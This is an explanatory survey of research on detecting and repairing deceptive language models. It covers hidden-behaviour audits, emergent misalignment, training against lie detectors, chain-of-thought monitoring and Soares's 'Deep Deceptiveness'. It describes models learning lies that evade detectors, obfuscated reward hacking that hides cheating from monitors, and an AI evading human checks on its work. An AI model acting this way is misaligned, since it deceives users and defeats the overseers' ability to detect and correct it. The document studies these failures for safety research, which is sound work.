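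If this worked, it would remove the bad goal and install a better one in a single operation. It would also get around point 17, because developers would edit the goal directly instead of hoping that training on outputs produced it. Wentworth says this would completely eliminate the inner alignment problem, the problem of getting a system to adopt the goal its developers chose. Developers would still have to choose a good goal.

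The proposal assumes a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, in which the AI ends up with an internal concept that matches something people would want it to aim at. It also assumes that the AI contains a general-purpose search that can take different goals. In the comments, Wentworth supports the second assumption by citing one person's job, which included finding housing for 13 people on two days' notice, setting moderation policies for a website, and shipping books abroad by Christmas. He argues that someone who can do all this must have some process that accepts many different goals, though he adds that most people seem not to use it most of the time.

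One commenter doubted that the AIs that matter will work this way, because search is slow compared with rules of thumb and training strongly favours efficiency. Even if an AI considers a million plans and chooses the best, most of the important work may go into deciding which million to consider. Changing G in the formula would then leave the range of p unchanged, so the AI would use the new goal to choose among plans it had generated for the old one.

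Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with very specialised shortcuts for winning. Someone could rewrite its goal to maximise the number of pawns it ever had, but its shortcuts would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. A retargeted AI might lose out to AIs whose shortcuts still fit their goals.

Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment, not the goal. For example, straight-line distance is a useful guide for getting between any two points in a maze. He expects a capable AI to have general methods for producing such shortcuts for new goals. The first commenter eventually agreed that a trained system could have the structure Wentworth described, and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. But he or she still expected real systems to rely more on skills specific to their training.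 They couldn't settle this by argument because the answer depends on what is inside the networks, which nobody can read well enough yet.

The assumption about concepts may also be only partly true. *The Pointer Resolution Problem*, a later post about the proposal, points out that an AI might have only a very fuzzy concept of what people care about. Connecting the search to the right concept could then still produce a badly defined goal.

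Yudkowsky and Soares don't appear to have discussed the proposal directly, but *AGI Ruin* is relevant to both assumptions. In point 22, Yudkowsky says that a relatively simple core structure explains why complicated minds work, and that this is why general intelligence exists. That makes a general-purpose search more plausible, but its goal may still not be stored in one place where someone could rewrite it. Point 33, on how alien an AI's thoughts are, is a reason to doubt that anyone could find a concept that matches what people want. Anthropic's lens experiments suggest that point 33 is too strong for concepts like "spider", but "what the user intends" is much harder to identify.

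In point 24, Yudkowsky also objects to the likely targets. He says human values are too complicated to teach an AI correctly on the first try. The alternative is to make the AI corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and shutdown even though it doesn't want exactly what people want. He thinks this conflicts with the AI's reasons for pursuing almost any goal. Wentworth's plan partly avoids the first objection, because the AI would already have the concept and developers would only have to find it. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in an AI's internal concepts than "human values".

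Wentworth doesn't claim that the method is safe enough for a superintelligence. He writes that aiming one at something slightly wrong would be "game over". He also thinks developers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before the AI acquired a dangerous goal of its own.

*Is Interpretability All We Need?* suggests the more modest step of discarding bad outputs and leaving the model as it is. Suppose a detector finds that a model is simulating a supervillain. That is no concern if the user asked for a superhero comic, but if the user asked for help with a United Nations disarmament conference, the system discards the text and tries again, perhaps with a slightly different prompt. The model keeps its fault, though, so safety depends entirely on the detector catching nearly every case.

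### Audits that end with a diagnosis

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, which Amodei cited as early evidence for his plan, tested detection. The successful blue teams identified the model's hidden objective, which is more than finding out that something is wrong. But repairing the model wasn't part of the game, so their success isn't evidence that they could have done it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a larger test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country, or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. An audit succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

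With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. Its best tool raised this to 58 percent without using the model's internals. With this tool, a second AI wrote many varied openings of text, and the model continued them outside its usual chat format. Interpretability tools helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five tools raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind of model. Adjusting activations to make a model more honest lowered the investigator's success rate to 22.3 percent.

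The experiment also shows why a planted fault is easier to remove than one that a model develops by itself. The researchers put each behaviour into a separate set of added weights, so they could have removed it by leaving those weights out. Developers who find that a model has become deceptive during normal training have no such set of weights to leave out. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the deception would be mixed up with abilities that the developers want to keep.

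### Personas that researchers can turn down

A fault deliberately trained into a model can still affect its behavior in ways nobody intended. Earlier researchers had found that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used interpretability to find out how this happens and then to suppress it.

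The OpenAI team reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight fields, using 6,000 questions in each. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. To find the mechanism, the researchers ran a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the model before and after this training. They picked 1,000 features that had become more active on a set of test questions, then turned up each one in the original model to see whether the model misbehaved. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment.

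The most powerful feature was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the faulty models. The researchers kept the reduction small enough that no more than 10 percent of answers became incoherent. They think the model had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that training on bad advice then strengthened the characters likely to give it, who also behave badly in other ways.

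*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Adjusting single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. In 2025, Anthropic researchers developed a related tool, persona vectors, which treat a character trait as a direction in a model's activations that researchers can measure and adjust.

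This is better evidence for repair than the auditing game. The OpenAI team detected the fault, located part of its mechanism and gave a plausible explanation of how it spread. Vetter's team added evidence about where the features came from. Interpretability alone was enough to suppress the fault, by adjusting the features. The model already had a well-behaved character to return to, so nobody had to supply a new one, much as Llama already knew how to compare decimals.

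Wang and colleagues also found that they could repair a misaligned model without interpretability. They retrained a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, using about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell from around 15 percent to 0.1 percent. Retraining on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, lowered the score to 0.5 percent. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that retraining on an unrelated subject mainly suppresses the spread of the misbehaviour, while the narrow habit that caused it can survive.

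Interpretability helped more with finding and explaining this fault than with fixing it. When as little as 5 percent of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, while the usual behavioural test still gave a misalignment score of 0. The researchers propose using such features as an early warning. They say their case was relatively easy because they already knew the bad behaviour, could readily reproduce it, and were comparing two versions of a model separated by only brief training. They don't claim that light retraining would remove every kind of misalignment.

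### Ten failures and mostly ordinary retraining

Developers might not need to understand a fault if they can measure it and keep trying repairs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten failures, including deception, hallucination, flattery of users' opinions (sycophancy) and power seeking. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked as automated researchers for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open-weight models, with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip per attempt. The copies could not use benchmark questions as training data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it significantly reduced the trained model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

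Chen and colleagues measured success on each benchmark as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

(score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

A model that improves from 60 to 70 percent has closed a quarter of the gap to 100 percent. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, so it drops to zero if the model fails to improve on any of them. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

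These results are partial improvements. On sycophancy, a run free to use any training method closed 26.4 percent of the gap. In three-turn conversations with an AI auditor trying to provoke bad behaviour, the winning method for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) reduced the harm score from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the score fell only from 7.5 to about 5.7.

Most of the repairs were ordinary retraining. Of 1,601 proposed methods, 56 percent mainly trained the model on examples of good answers, and another 28 percent trained it to prefer good answers to bad ones. Interpretability had a supporting role. About a quarter of the methods used activation steering, which adds or removes a direction in the model's activations that is linked to some behaviour. Some methods for resisting jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) edited the direction that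 controls refusal.

Steering seems to have been most useful against sycophancy. The winning method pushed the model's activations away from the sycophantic direction, recorded the adjusted model's answers, and trained the original model to answer the same way. When the team allowed only training on example answers, the best method closed 6 percent of the gap. This rose to 18.7 percent when the model could also learn from the full output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, and to 26.4 percent with no restrictions. The team attributes most of that last gain to steering. The size of the gain is uncertain because the comparison used single runs on one failure, but a direction found inside the model did make retraining work better.

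Chen and colleagues trained a model to hallucinate less, so that it made fewer claims its source text didn't support. They did this without locating the parts that cause hallucination or trying to remove them. Yudkowsky and Soares were right that nobody could remove those parts, but the study weakens hallucination as a reason to think detection is useless, because a developer who can measure a fault may be able to reduce it without understanding it.

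But the study also illustrates point 17. When the automated researchers worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, the figures were −11.9 and 2.0 percent. The model had learned to do well on one set of questions rather than to ignore hidden instructions in general. Using several benchmarks helped, but all of them still measure outputs.

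The researchers met a similar problem when they worked on ten failures at once in a larger model. The highest-scoring version closed far more of the gap than the best acceptable one, but it also refused harmless requests more often. A model can easily look safer by refusing more, without getting any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The team had anticipated this and rejected such versions, but a developer who didn't check for it would have mistaken the highest-scoring version for a better repair.

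The approach has at least some use on frontier models. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours and with about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 percent. The released model scored 72 percent after the company's full training. The researchers didn't test whether any of their repairs last through extensive further training on other tasks.

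None of these experiments shows that developers put the right goal into a model. A model that wanted to avoid deception could get the same score as one that had learned which deceptive answers lose marks. The method also works only on faults that someone has already recognized and built tests for, and Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a weakness. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn about AIs doing alignment research that people find hard to check. The results could look compelling and still contain serious errors that neither people nor AIs notice, even if none of the AIs is trying to sabotage the work. Developers would then go ahead with a misaligned system, confident that they had fixed it.

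## What happens when a model is trained against a detector

A developer whose detector has caught a model deceiving people could then train the model by penalising it whenever the detector goes off. Amodei advised developers to be very hesitant about this. Yudkowsky gives the general argument against it in point 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, where he writes that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts trains partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

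The argument needs only a small addition to the loss. Suppose developers add a penalty to it:

L′ = L + λD

Here L is the model's original loss, D the share of its responses that the detector flags, and λ the weight of the penalty. D is zero both for a model that never deceives anyone and for one whose deceptions all go unflagged. The penalty is therefore the same for both, and any difference in L′ comes from L. If people rate a flattering lie above an unwelcome truth, L is lower for the model that lies. The model doesn't have to know about the detector or intend to fool it, because gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever lowers L′.

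### Two ways to silence an alarm

Suppose a model gives 100 responses and 40 are deceptive. The detector catches 32 of the 40, never flags an honest response, and does not change during training. Developers train the model until the detector flags nothing. All 32 flagged responses might become honest, or 16 might become honest while the other 16 stay deceptive in a form the detector misses.

| Responses | Before training | If all 32 become honest | If only 16 become honest |
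|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 | 92 | 76 |
| Deceptive and flagged | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive and not flagged | 8 | 8 | 24 |

The detector flags nothing in either case. Even when only 16 responses become honest, the model deceives people less than before, 24 times instead of 40. But the number of undetected lies has tripled from 8 to 24, and the detector, which used to catch four lies in five, now catches none. To find out which case they are in, the developers need another way to spot lies, one they kept out of the training. This is why Amodei wants to treat interpretability as a test set.

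They could also have used the detector as a filter, throwing away the 32 flagged responses and leaving the model unchanged. Of the 68 responses left, 8 (about 12 percent) would be deceptive, and the detector would still catch four in five of the model's later deceptive responses.

The illustration is optimistic in assuming that the 60 honest responses stay honest. If an undetected lie earns more reward than the truth, training can make those responses deceptive too.

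### An experiment with 65,000 pairs of answers

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested a case in which undetected lies did earn more reward. Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an app has mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies that it happened.

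The experiment imitates a developer who can't afford to have experts check everything:

1. The researchers took 5 percent of the examples, with correct labels, and trained a probe to tell lies from truthful answers by the activations in the middle layer of a small Llama model.
2. They ran the probe on the remaining answers. A simulated cheap reviewer, who is easily fooled, handled the unflagged lies, and a simulated expert handled the flagged ones.
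3. They gave an unflagged lie a score of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a flagged lie −1, and turned these scores into preferences between the two answers in each pair.
4. They trained the model on the preferences, then had GPT-4o judge whether its new answers were deceptive. GPT-4o agreed with human judgements 91 percent of the time.

The third step uses a standard formula for the chance that a reviewer prefers the truthful answer:

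P = exp(Rₜ) / (exp(Rₜ) + exp(R_d))

where Rₜ is the score of the truthful answer and R_d that of the deceptive one. An unflagged lie beats the truth about 73 percent of the time, and a flagged lie about 12 percent.

The results depended heavily on the detection rate, the share of lies that the probe flagged. The researchers could raise it by lowering the alarm threshold, but the probe then flagged more honest answers too. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it generates its own answers and receives a score for each. When the detection rate was below about 75 percent, the resulting models lied in over 85 percent of their answers. At a rate of 57 percent, the model lied in 93 percent of its answers, and almost all of those lies fell below the alarm threshold. At a rate of 95 percent, the model lied in only 8 percent of its answers.

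Reviewers sometimes reward lies, but that doesn't fully explain the high rates. If the detector catches 70 percent of lies, the chances above mean that the preferences favour the lie in only about 30 percent of pairs. A model that just reproduced those preferences would tell the truth most of the time. Reinforcement learning instead trained the model to use the kind of lie that was rewarded almost everywhere it could, which is a much worse result than the 24 undetected lies in the illustration.

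### What made the difference

Cundy and Gleave found three factors that decided whether a model became honest or evasive. One was the detector's accuracy. At high detection rates, the preference data contain too few successful lies for the model to learn much from them.

How much the model explored also mattered. The researchers also used direct preference optimization, which trains on the existing pairs without letting the model try out answers of its own. Models trained this way lied in fewer than 25 percent of answers at realistic detection rates, and the rate rose gradually as the detector got worse. They had the same information as the other models but less opportunity to discover which lies got past the detector. The drawback is that methods that let a model explore generally produce better models.

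The last factor was how far the model could move from its starting point. In reinforcement learning, developers often subtract a penalty for drift from the reward:

J = R − β D_KL(π‖π₀)

Here R is the reward, π is the model in training, π₀ is a reference version from before reinforcement learning, and D_KL measures how differently the two respond. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, the model told undetected lies in roughly 90 percent of answers when β was below 0.05, and raising β reduced deception towards zero. With a detector that caught about 90 percent, β mattered much less.

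A developer who trains with a lie detector may get an honest model or one that lies almost constantly and evades the detector. Cundy and Gleave say that optimizing against monitoring metrics seems unwise in general, but they expect developers to do something similar because it saves money. For those developers, they recommend a detection rate above 90 percent, training methods with little exploration, a strong penalty for drift from an honest model, and a separate monitor not used in training.

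Many of the evasive models' lies scored too low to set off the alarm but still much higher than honest answers. A developer who looked at the scores instead of only counting alarms could have seen that something had changed. A lower threshold could have caught many of the lies, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

The experiment is also an indirect test of point 27. The probe always read the original model's activations as it processed an answer, not those of the model being trained. The experiment therefore tests whether training favours lies that a detector misses, and provides less evidence about whether a model would learn to make its own thoughts unreadable. The Llama models had also been trained to be honest before the experiment began, and Cundy and Gleave note that a different starting model might give different results.

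### The same method on larger models

The 2025 experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights and showed no clear trend with size. A trend in either direction was plausible. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but larger models need fewer examples to learn, so they might learn from the few lies that get past a good detector.

Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models of up to 405 billion weights. To compare the models fairly, they adjusted the penalty during training so that each drifted about equally far from its reference version, with D_KL near 0.15. With a detector that caught 99 percent of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34 percent in the smallest model to 14 percent in the largest.

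The detector was already very accurate on the small models, so it doesn't seem to be the main reason for the fall. Reinforcement learning needs a reward model, a separate network that learns to predict the reviewers' preferences. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that larger reward models tended to better represent the cheap reviewer's preference for undetected lies, at least when the detector caught 80 percent of lies or fewer. By itself, this should have made large models more deceptive. But before reinforcement learning, each model was trained to imitate the preferred answers, and the larger ones came out of that stage more honest. The penalty for drift then kept them close to that starting point.

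Some of the remaining 14 percent may come from a model imitating the simulated preferences rather than evading the detector. Even with a detection rate of 99 percent, those preferences favour the lie in about one pair in eight, mostly because the expert sometimes chooses a lie the detector has flagged.

The trend is encouraging, but the evidence for the largest model is thin because the team could do only a few runs at that size. The decline was statistically robust for detection rates of 80 percent or more, even when the largest model is excluded. Alibaba's Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend up to 32 billion weights.

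The team also tried a version without the expert, which is closer to what point 27 describes. Every flagged answer gets a negative score, whether or not it is a lie. At detection rates of 90 percent or more, both versions ended up with roughly 10 to 20 percent undetected deception. With a good detector, then, training without anyone checking the flagged answers was not much worse than having an expert check them.

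The researchers stress that detectors are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the examples used to train a detector and those it is later used on. Hollinsworth and colleagues report figures for detectors that catch 90 percent of lies. A detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3 percent of Llama's honest answers and 1.9 percent of Qwen's. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7 and 14 percent of Llama's honest answers. A detector trained on questions that pressure a model to lie flagged between 43 and 67 percent of Qwen's honest answers.

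A similar problem arose when the researchers trained a detector on text by other models and applied it to a model's own answers. In a model with 8 billion weights, it flagged more than half of the honest answers at high detection rates. Having experts review that many answers would leave little saving. The cheaper version avoids this expense, and in one test it produced no more deception even when the detector flagged about half of the honest answers. But the team didn't measure how its training affected the models' other abilities, and penalising half of all honest answers could easily harm them.

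These mismatched detectors kept undetected deception about as low as the original one did, which is reassuring. But the researchers could set the detection rate because they knew which DolusChat answers were lies. A developer without labelled lies from the new task couldn't check whether the detector caught 90 percent of the model's lies or 60 percent. In the 2025 experiment, the model was mostly honest at the higher rate and lied almost all the time at the lower one.

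### Penalising the chain of thought

OpenAI has tested a similar idea on the chain of thought. In 2025, *CoT Monitoring* reported that GPT-4o, with only a prompt, was very effective at catching a more advanced model cheating on programming tasks. It did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers then penalised the model when its reasoning showed a plan to cheat. According to Cundy and Gleave, the chain of thought changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor, and the researchers saw "obfuscated reward hacking", which is cheating that the written reasoning doesn't reveal.

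This is the clearest confirmation of point 27 so far, because the penalty applied directly to the stated thoughts. The developers also lost a way to detect cheating. Before the penalty, the model cheated and wrote down its plans, so they could have used the monitor to find the cheating and fix the tasks that encouraged it.

OpenAI has since advised developers to monitor a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but keep it out of the reward. On 28 September 2026 it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for what developers should document before they continue a large reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, under the guidelines automated graders, the AI systems that score a model's work during training, should not be able to see its step-by-step reasoning. The graders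 should still penalise a model that tries to exploit its test environment.

The rule doesn't remove all pressure on the reasoning. The same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, so training that changes one may also change the other. OpenAI therefore has to check whether its monitors still work, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment. These checks are meant to catch changes like the decline OpenAI reported for Astra, though that decline alone doesn't show that anyone trained against the chain of thought.

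Developers have also found the rule easy to break by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes an error that exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood blames Anthropic for not changing its procedures after an earlier, smaller error with Opus 4.6.

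OpenAI made a similar mistake by letting graders see the reasoning during some of the training of its recent models. It investigated and presented evidence that the models had not become harder to monitor. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from Redwood, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. So exposing reasoning to a grader doesn't always do visible damage. It probably matters whether the grader is designed to penalize certain thoughts or merely has access to them while scoring something else.

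Models may also differ in how easily they can change what they write. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* calls models' limited control over their written reasoning reassuring for safety. If a model can't easily reason one way and write another, training is more likely to remove a bad plan along with the words for it. But this protection depends on a limitation that developers can't assume later models will share.

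### The case for training on internal signals

Some researchers want to use interpretability in training deliberately. FAR.AI's experiments do this by using the probe's reading of the activations to determine which answers the model learns to prefer. An earlier experiment, which Cundy and Gleave cite, used a probe for sycophancy to help score a model's candidate answers, and this made the model less sycophantic. The steering against sycophancy in Chen and colleagues' study is another example.

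In March 2026, FAR.AI's Deception Team explained in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* why it expects tools that read activations to withstand training better than monitors that read only text. The team argues that a model has difficulty learning entirely new internal representations late in training, and that suppressing its existing ones, which serve many purposes, tends to make it less capable. A model that deceives people strategically also has to keep track of the truth it is hiding, so information about the deception should be somewhere in its activations. This argument doesn't cover deception that the model doesn't represent as deception.

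The team also points out that ordinary training puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. This is a good reason to trust a probe that developers keep out of training, but it doesn't support training on the probe, which would put more pressure on the activations.

There is evidence that enough training pressure can defeat a probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by other researchers in which language models learned to evade monitors of their activations. The models were trained directly to keep a behaviour while lowering the monitor's score. Those researchers were trying to produce evasion, so their result shows that it is possible, but not how often it would happen when developers want honesty.

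FAR.AI tries to reduce the danger by using the probe only to decide which answers an expert should review. The model never receives the probe's score as a reward. This makes the pressure to evade the probe less direct but doesn't remove it, because the reward model learns from preferences that already reflect what the probe missed. The models that lied in over 85 percent of their answers were trained this way.

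The best argument for training a model against a detector may be that training on human ratings does the same thing. The raters are the detector, and the model can raise its score by being right or by seeming right to them. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that reinforcement learning without a lie detector can also increase deception if the reviewers usually prefer lies. A developer who rejects probes because of point 27 still has to train the model on something, and a probe that catches 95 percent of lies may do less harm than a reviewer who misses most of them.

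A reliable lie detector would also change what Yudkowsky considers the most lethal problem, that developers get only one try. The FAR.AI team argues that it would let developers find failures during evaluation, correct their training methods, and evaluate again. They don't claim to have such a detector, and they say the research doesn't yet support using lie detection to produce alignment, not just monitor it. Their plan also involves some selection against the detector. A developer who tries 20 training methods and keeps the one that triggers the fewest alarms may have chosen the most honest model or the one whose lies the detector is worst at catching. But choosing once among 20 methods gives evasion much less opportunity to develop than reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model after every batch of answers.

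### When point 27 holds

Point 27, read as a claim about what training rewards, holds in all of FAR.AI's experiments, including those that produced honest models. Cundy and Gleave say that under their scoring, the best strategy is still to lie whenever the detector will miss it. Either training had not produced that strategy in the honest models, or the penalty for drift had prevented it. Yudkowsky also says only that training *partially* favours hidden bad thoughts, so an experiment in which most answers become honest doesn't contradict him.

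The prediction that training against a detector will ruin the detector holds when the detector misses a substantial share of the lies, the lies it misses earn more reward than the truth, and the model can explore freely. It also held when OpenAI penalised the chain of thought directly. It fails, or matters little, when the detector catches nearly all the lies that occur in training and the model starts out honest and stays close to where it started. It doesn't apply when developers use the detector only to inspect models or discard them, as long as they don't keep adjusting a model until it passes.

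Developers can meet the favourable conditions on DolusChat, where every lie is labelled and contradicts something in the conversation. Those conditions will be harder to meet with the models that worry MIRI. A detection rate measured on known lies is little evidence of how well a detector will catch kinds of lies nobody has collected. Developers of the most advanced models also increasingly use reinforcement learning with a weak penalty for drift, and Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that very aggressive training runs may let a model change more than theirs did.

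The most serious difficulty for a plan to repair a deceptive model is that the model starts out deceptive. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments, how often a model deceived people before reinforcement learning helped predict how often it did so afterwards, and in most comparisons this mattered about as much as the reward model's preference for lies. A penalty for drifting from the original model protects whatever honesty or deception was already there, but relaxing it gives a deceptive model more freedom to find lies that the detector misses.

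## Deception without a recognizably deceptive thought

Soares (2023) argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that a capable AI could deceive its operators without ever having a thought that looks deceptive. In his view, training the AI against a lie detector would not solve this problem, even if the detector made no mistakes. He published the post in March 2023, after talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that simply training AIs not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working. He sees deception mainly as an example of a broader difficulty, which is that general reasoning can reach a result by routes that nobody thought to train against.

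### Five premises

Soares makes the argument partly through a story, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Deceiving the operators would in fact help the system achieve some of its goals.
2. A general reasoner is good at noticing facts that could help it and exploiting them.
3. It does this with general habits of reasoning, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. Each habit is useful and innocent.
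4. The system can combine these habits in new ways, and some combinations will exploit the usefulness of deception without including any step that matches a learned pattern of deception.
5. Developers can't train away the habits, or the ability to combine them, without crippling the system's general reasoning.

If all five are true, developers can penalize every sign of deception they recognize, watch the signs disappear, and still have a system that starts deceiving them once it is capable enough.

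The first premise is that an AI's situation can make deception useful, whatever training has taught it to think about deception. If the operators would stop a project that the AI is working on, deceiving them helps the project. Soares has compared hiding this advantage from an AI to keeping it from learning that the Earth is round. Flat-Earth writings might be enough to mislead a weak system. A more capable one could work out the truth from shadows in two cities, as Eratosthenes did, and developers couldn't prevent that without depriving it of trigonometry. Soares thinks that advantages are as hard to hide from a capable system as truths are, though he admits that he hasn't defended the analogy in much detail.

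His story, which he calls fanciful and unlikely, is about an AI that works with a biology laboratory. Training has given it a mechanism that shuts down any thought leading towards deception. Human checks get in the way of its work, and it can't think about evading them. It can still notice obstacles and apply its usual methods to them. These eventually produce a plan that evades the checks but is described too abstractly for the mechanism to recognize. The AI also notices that some of its thoughts keep failing, and investigates this as it would any other malfunction.

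### Why an accurate detector would not be enough

Suppose a detector D gives 1 for every thought about misleading someone and 0 for every other thought, and is never wrong. For a plan that the system built up from the thoughts t₁ to tₙ, the detector might report

D(t₁) = D(t₂) = … = D(tₙ) = 0

and the plan could still leave the operators with a false belief. Whether a plan deceives people depends on what they know and how they will react, and none of the separate thoughts has to mention either. Point 27 of *AGI Ruin* concerns deceptive thoughts that a detector misses, but here there may be no such thought to miss.

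Developers could have the detector evaluate whole plans instead. It would then have to work out how each plan would affect people's beliefs, which is much more like predicting the future than reading a thought. They could also make the detector more sensitive, so that it flagged abstract reasoning about getting around obstacles. But the same reasoning is useful in strategy games and many ordinary problems, and Soares expects the AI system to get worse at those.

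Soares also doesn't expect developers to catch the problem while it is small. Gradient descent changes a network in small steps, but those steps may all improve the general habits on harmless tasks. The first deceptive use of those habits can then come suddenly, with no slightly deceptive earlier version to train against. For the same reason, Soares isn't very reassured when training seems to make a weak system honest. He points out that people who would never stab a hundred civilians may still be willing to drop a nuclear bomb that kills tens of thousands.

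In the most extreme case, an AI decides that a task is too hard for it and writes another AI to do it. If it doesn't copy its own aversion to deception into the new system, the new system may deceive people. This omission is not in itself a deceptive act, so a detector trained to recognize thoughts about manipulating people would have nothing to detect.

### Two solutions, one of which needs better interpretability

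Soares allows two ways to solve the problem. First, developers could make the first premise false by building an AI whose goals really wouldn't be served by deception. However hard it thought about whether to deceive its operators, the correct answer would be no. This would take something close to a full solution to alignment, whereas training against deception was appealing because it seemed to need much less.

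Developers could also make sure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that leads it to notice and exploit the usefulness of deception. Soares doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it requires "a pretty deep understanding of what cognitive patterns the AI has available" and of how the AI recombines them. He imagines operators who control which subjects the AI thinks about and get an alert whenever a clever new combination of thoughts makes the AI expect much more success. A large team that understands AI psychology would review each new combination.

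This solution requires far more interpretability than a detector provides. A detector only has to identify a certain kind of thought, while Soares's reviewers would have to know how thoughts combine, what the combinations lead to, and which new ones the system might form. Neither Anthropic's Jacobian lens nor circuit tracing can show all of this. So *Deep Deceptiveness* argues against relying on shallow interpretability and gives a reason to want the deeper kind.

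Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on getting AIs to report what they know, questioned a draft of the post. By Soares's account, Xu thought that people who want non-deceptive AI mostly hope to train it to report its internals faithfully, not just to penalise deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major companies who proposed just penalising it. He also thought that honest reporting would face a similar difficulty, since an AI may understand its internals without caring about reporting them. Xu then asked why an AI that couldn't think about deception directly would find such an elaborate way around the block before a mundane one. Soares called this a fine question and left it open.

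### Whether an honest planner would catch itself

Several readers replied in the comments that an AI could use its intelligence to avoid deception. One pointed out that deception is a relation between a system and a person. A false belief in an operator's head is therefore a consequence of a plan, like a broken window, and a planner can predict it and avoid it in the normal way. If G(o) measures how well an outcome o meets the AI's other goals, and F(o) measures how far people end up deceived, the AI would choose the plan with the highest value of

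G(o) − cF(o)

where c is a large number. This takes care of innocent steps that add up to a deception, because the AI checks where the plan leads and not what each thought looks like.

Another commenter compared such an AI to people who run a business and refuse to break certain rules. One of them suggests letting an automatic search make the decisions and hiring contractors to carry them out, so that nobody in the business does anything wrong. A colleague objects that this is just a way around the rules. An AI that cared about honesty could object to its own workarounds for the same reason, and might also resist changes that would make it care less.

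These replies describe Soares's first solution and suggest that it may be easier to reach than he thinks. They don't show that any of the five premises is false for the system in his story, which has a block against deceptive thoughts but no wish to be honest. The remaining dispute is over whether training can produce an AI that wants to avoid deceiving people. A commenter who was hopeful about this conceded that, by default, punishing an AI for deception looks the same as punishing it for getting caught.

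A more pessimistic commenter expected penalties to produce only reflexes, which the AI would treat as obstacles once it began to reflect on its goals. The hopeful commenter saw no reason why the wish to be honest should lose out to the wish to finish a project. An agent can hold two competing goals indefinitely. Suppose it values progress A and honesty B according to

U = log A + log B

and the amount of each is proportional to the effort it spends on it. It gets the most value by dividing its effort equally, and it never gives up either goal entirely, because U falls without limit as A or B approaches zero. That shows a stable balance is possible, though not that training would lead to one. The balance is also not very comforting, since an agent like this would give up some honesty whenever it gained enough progress in return.

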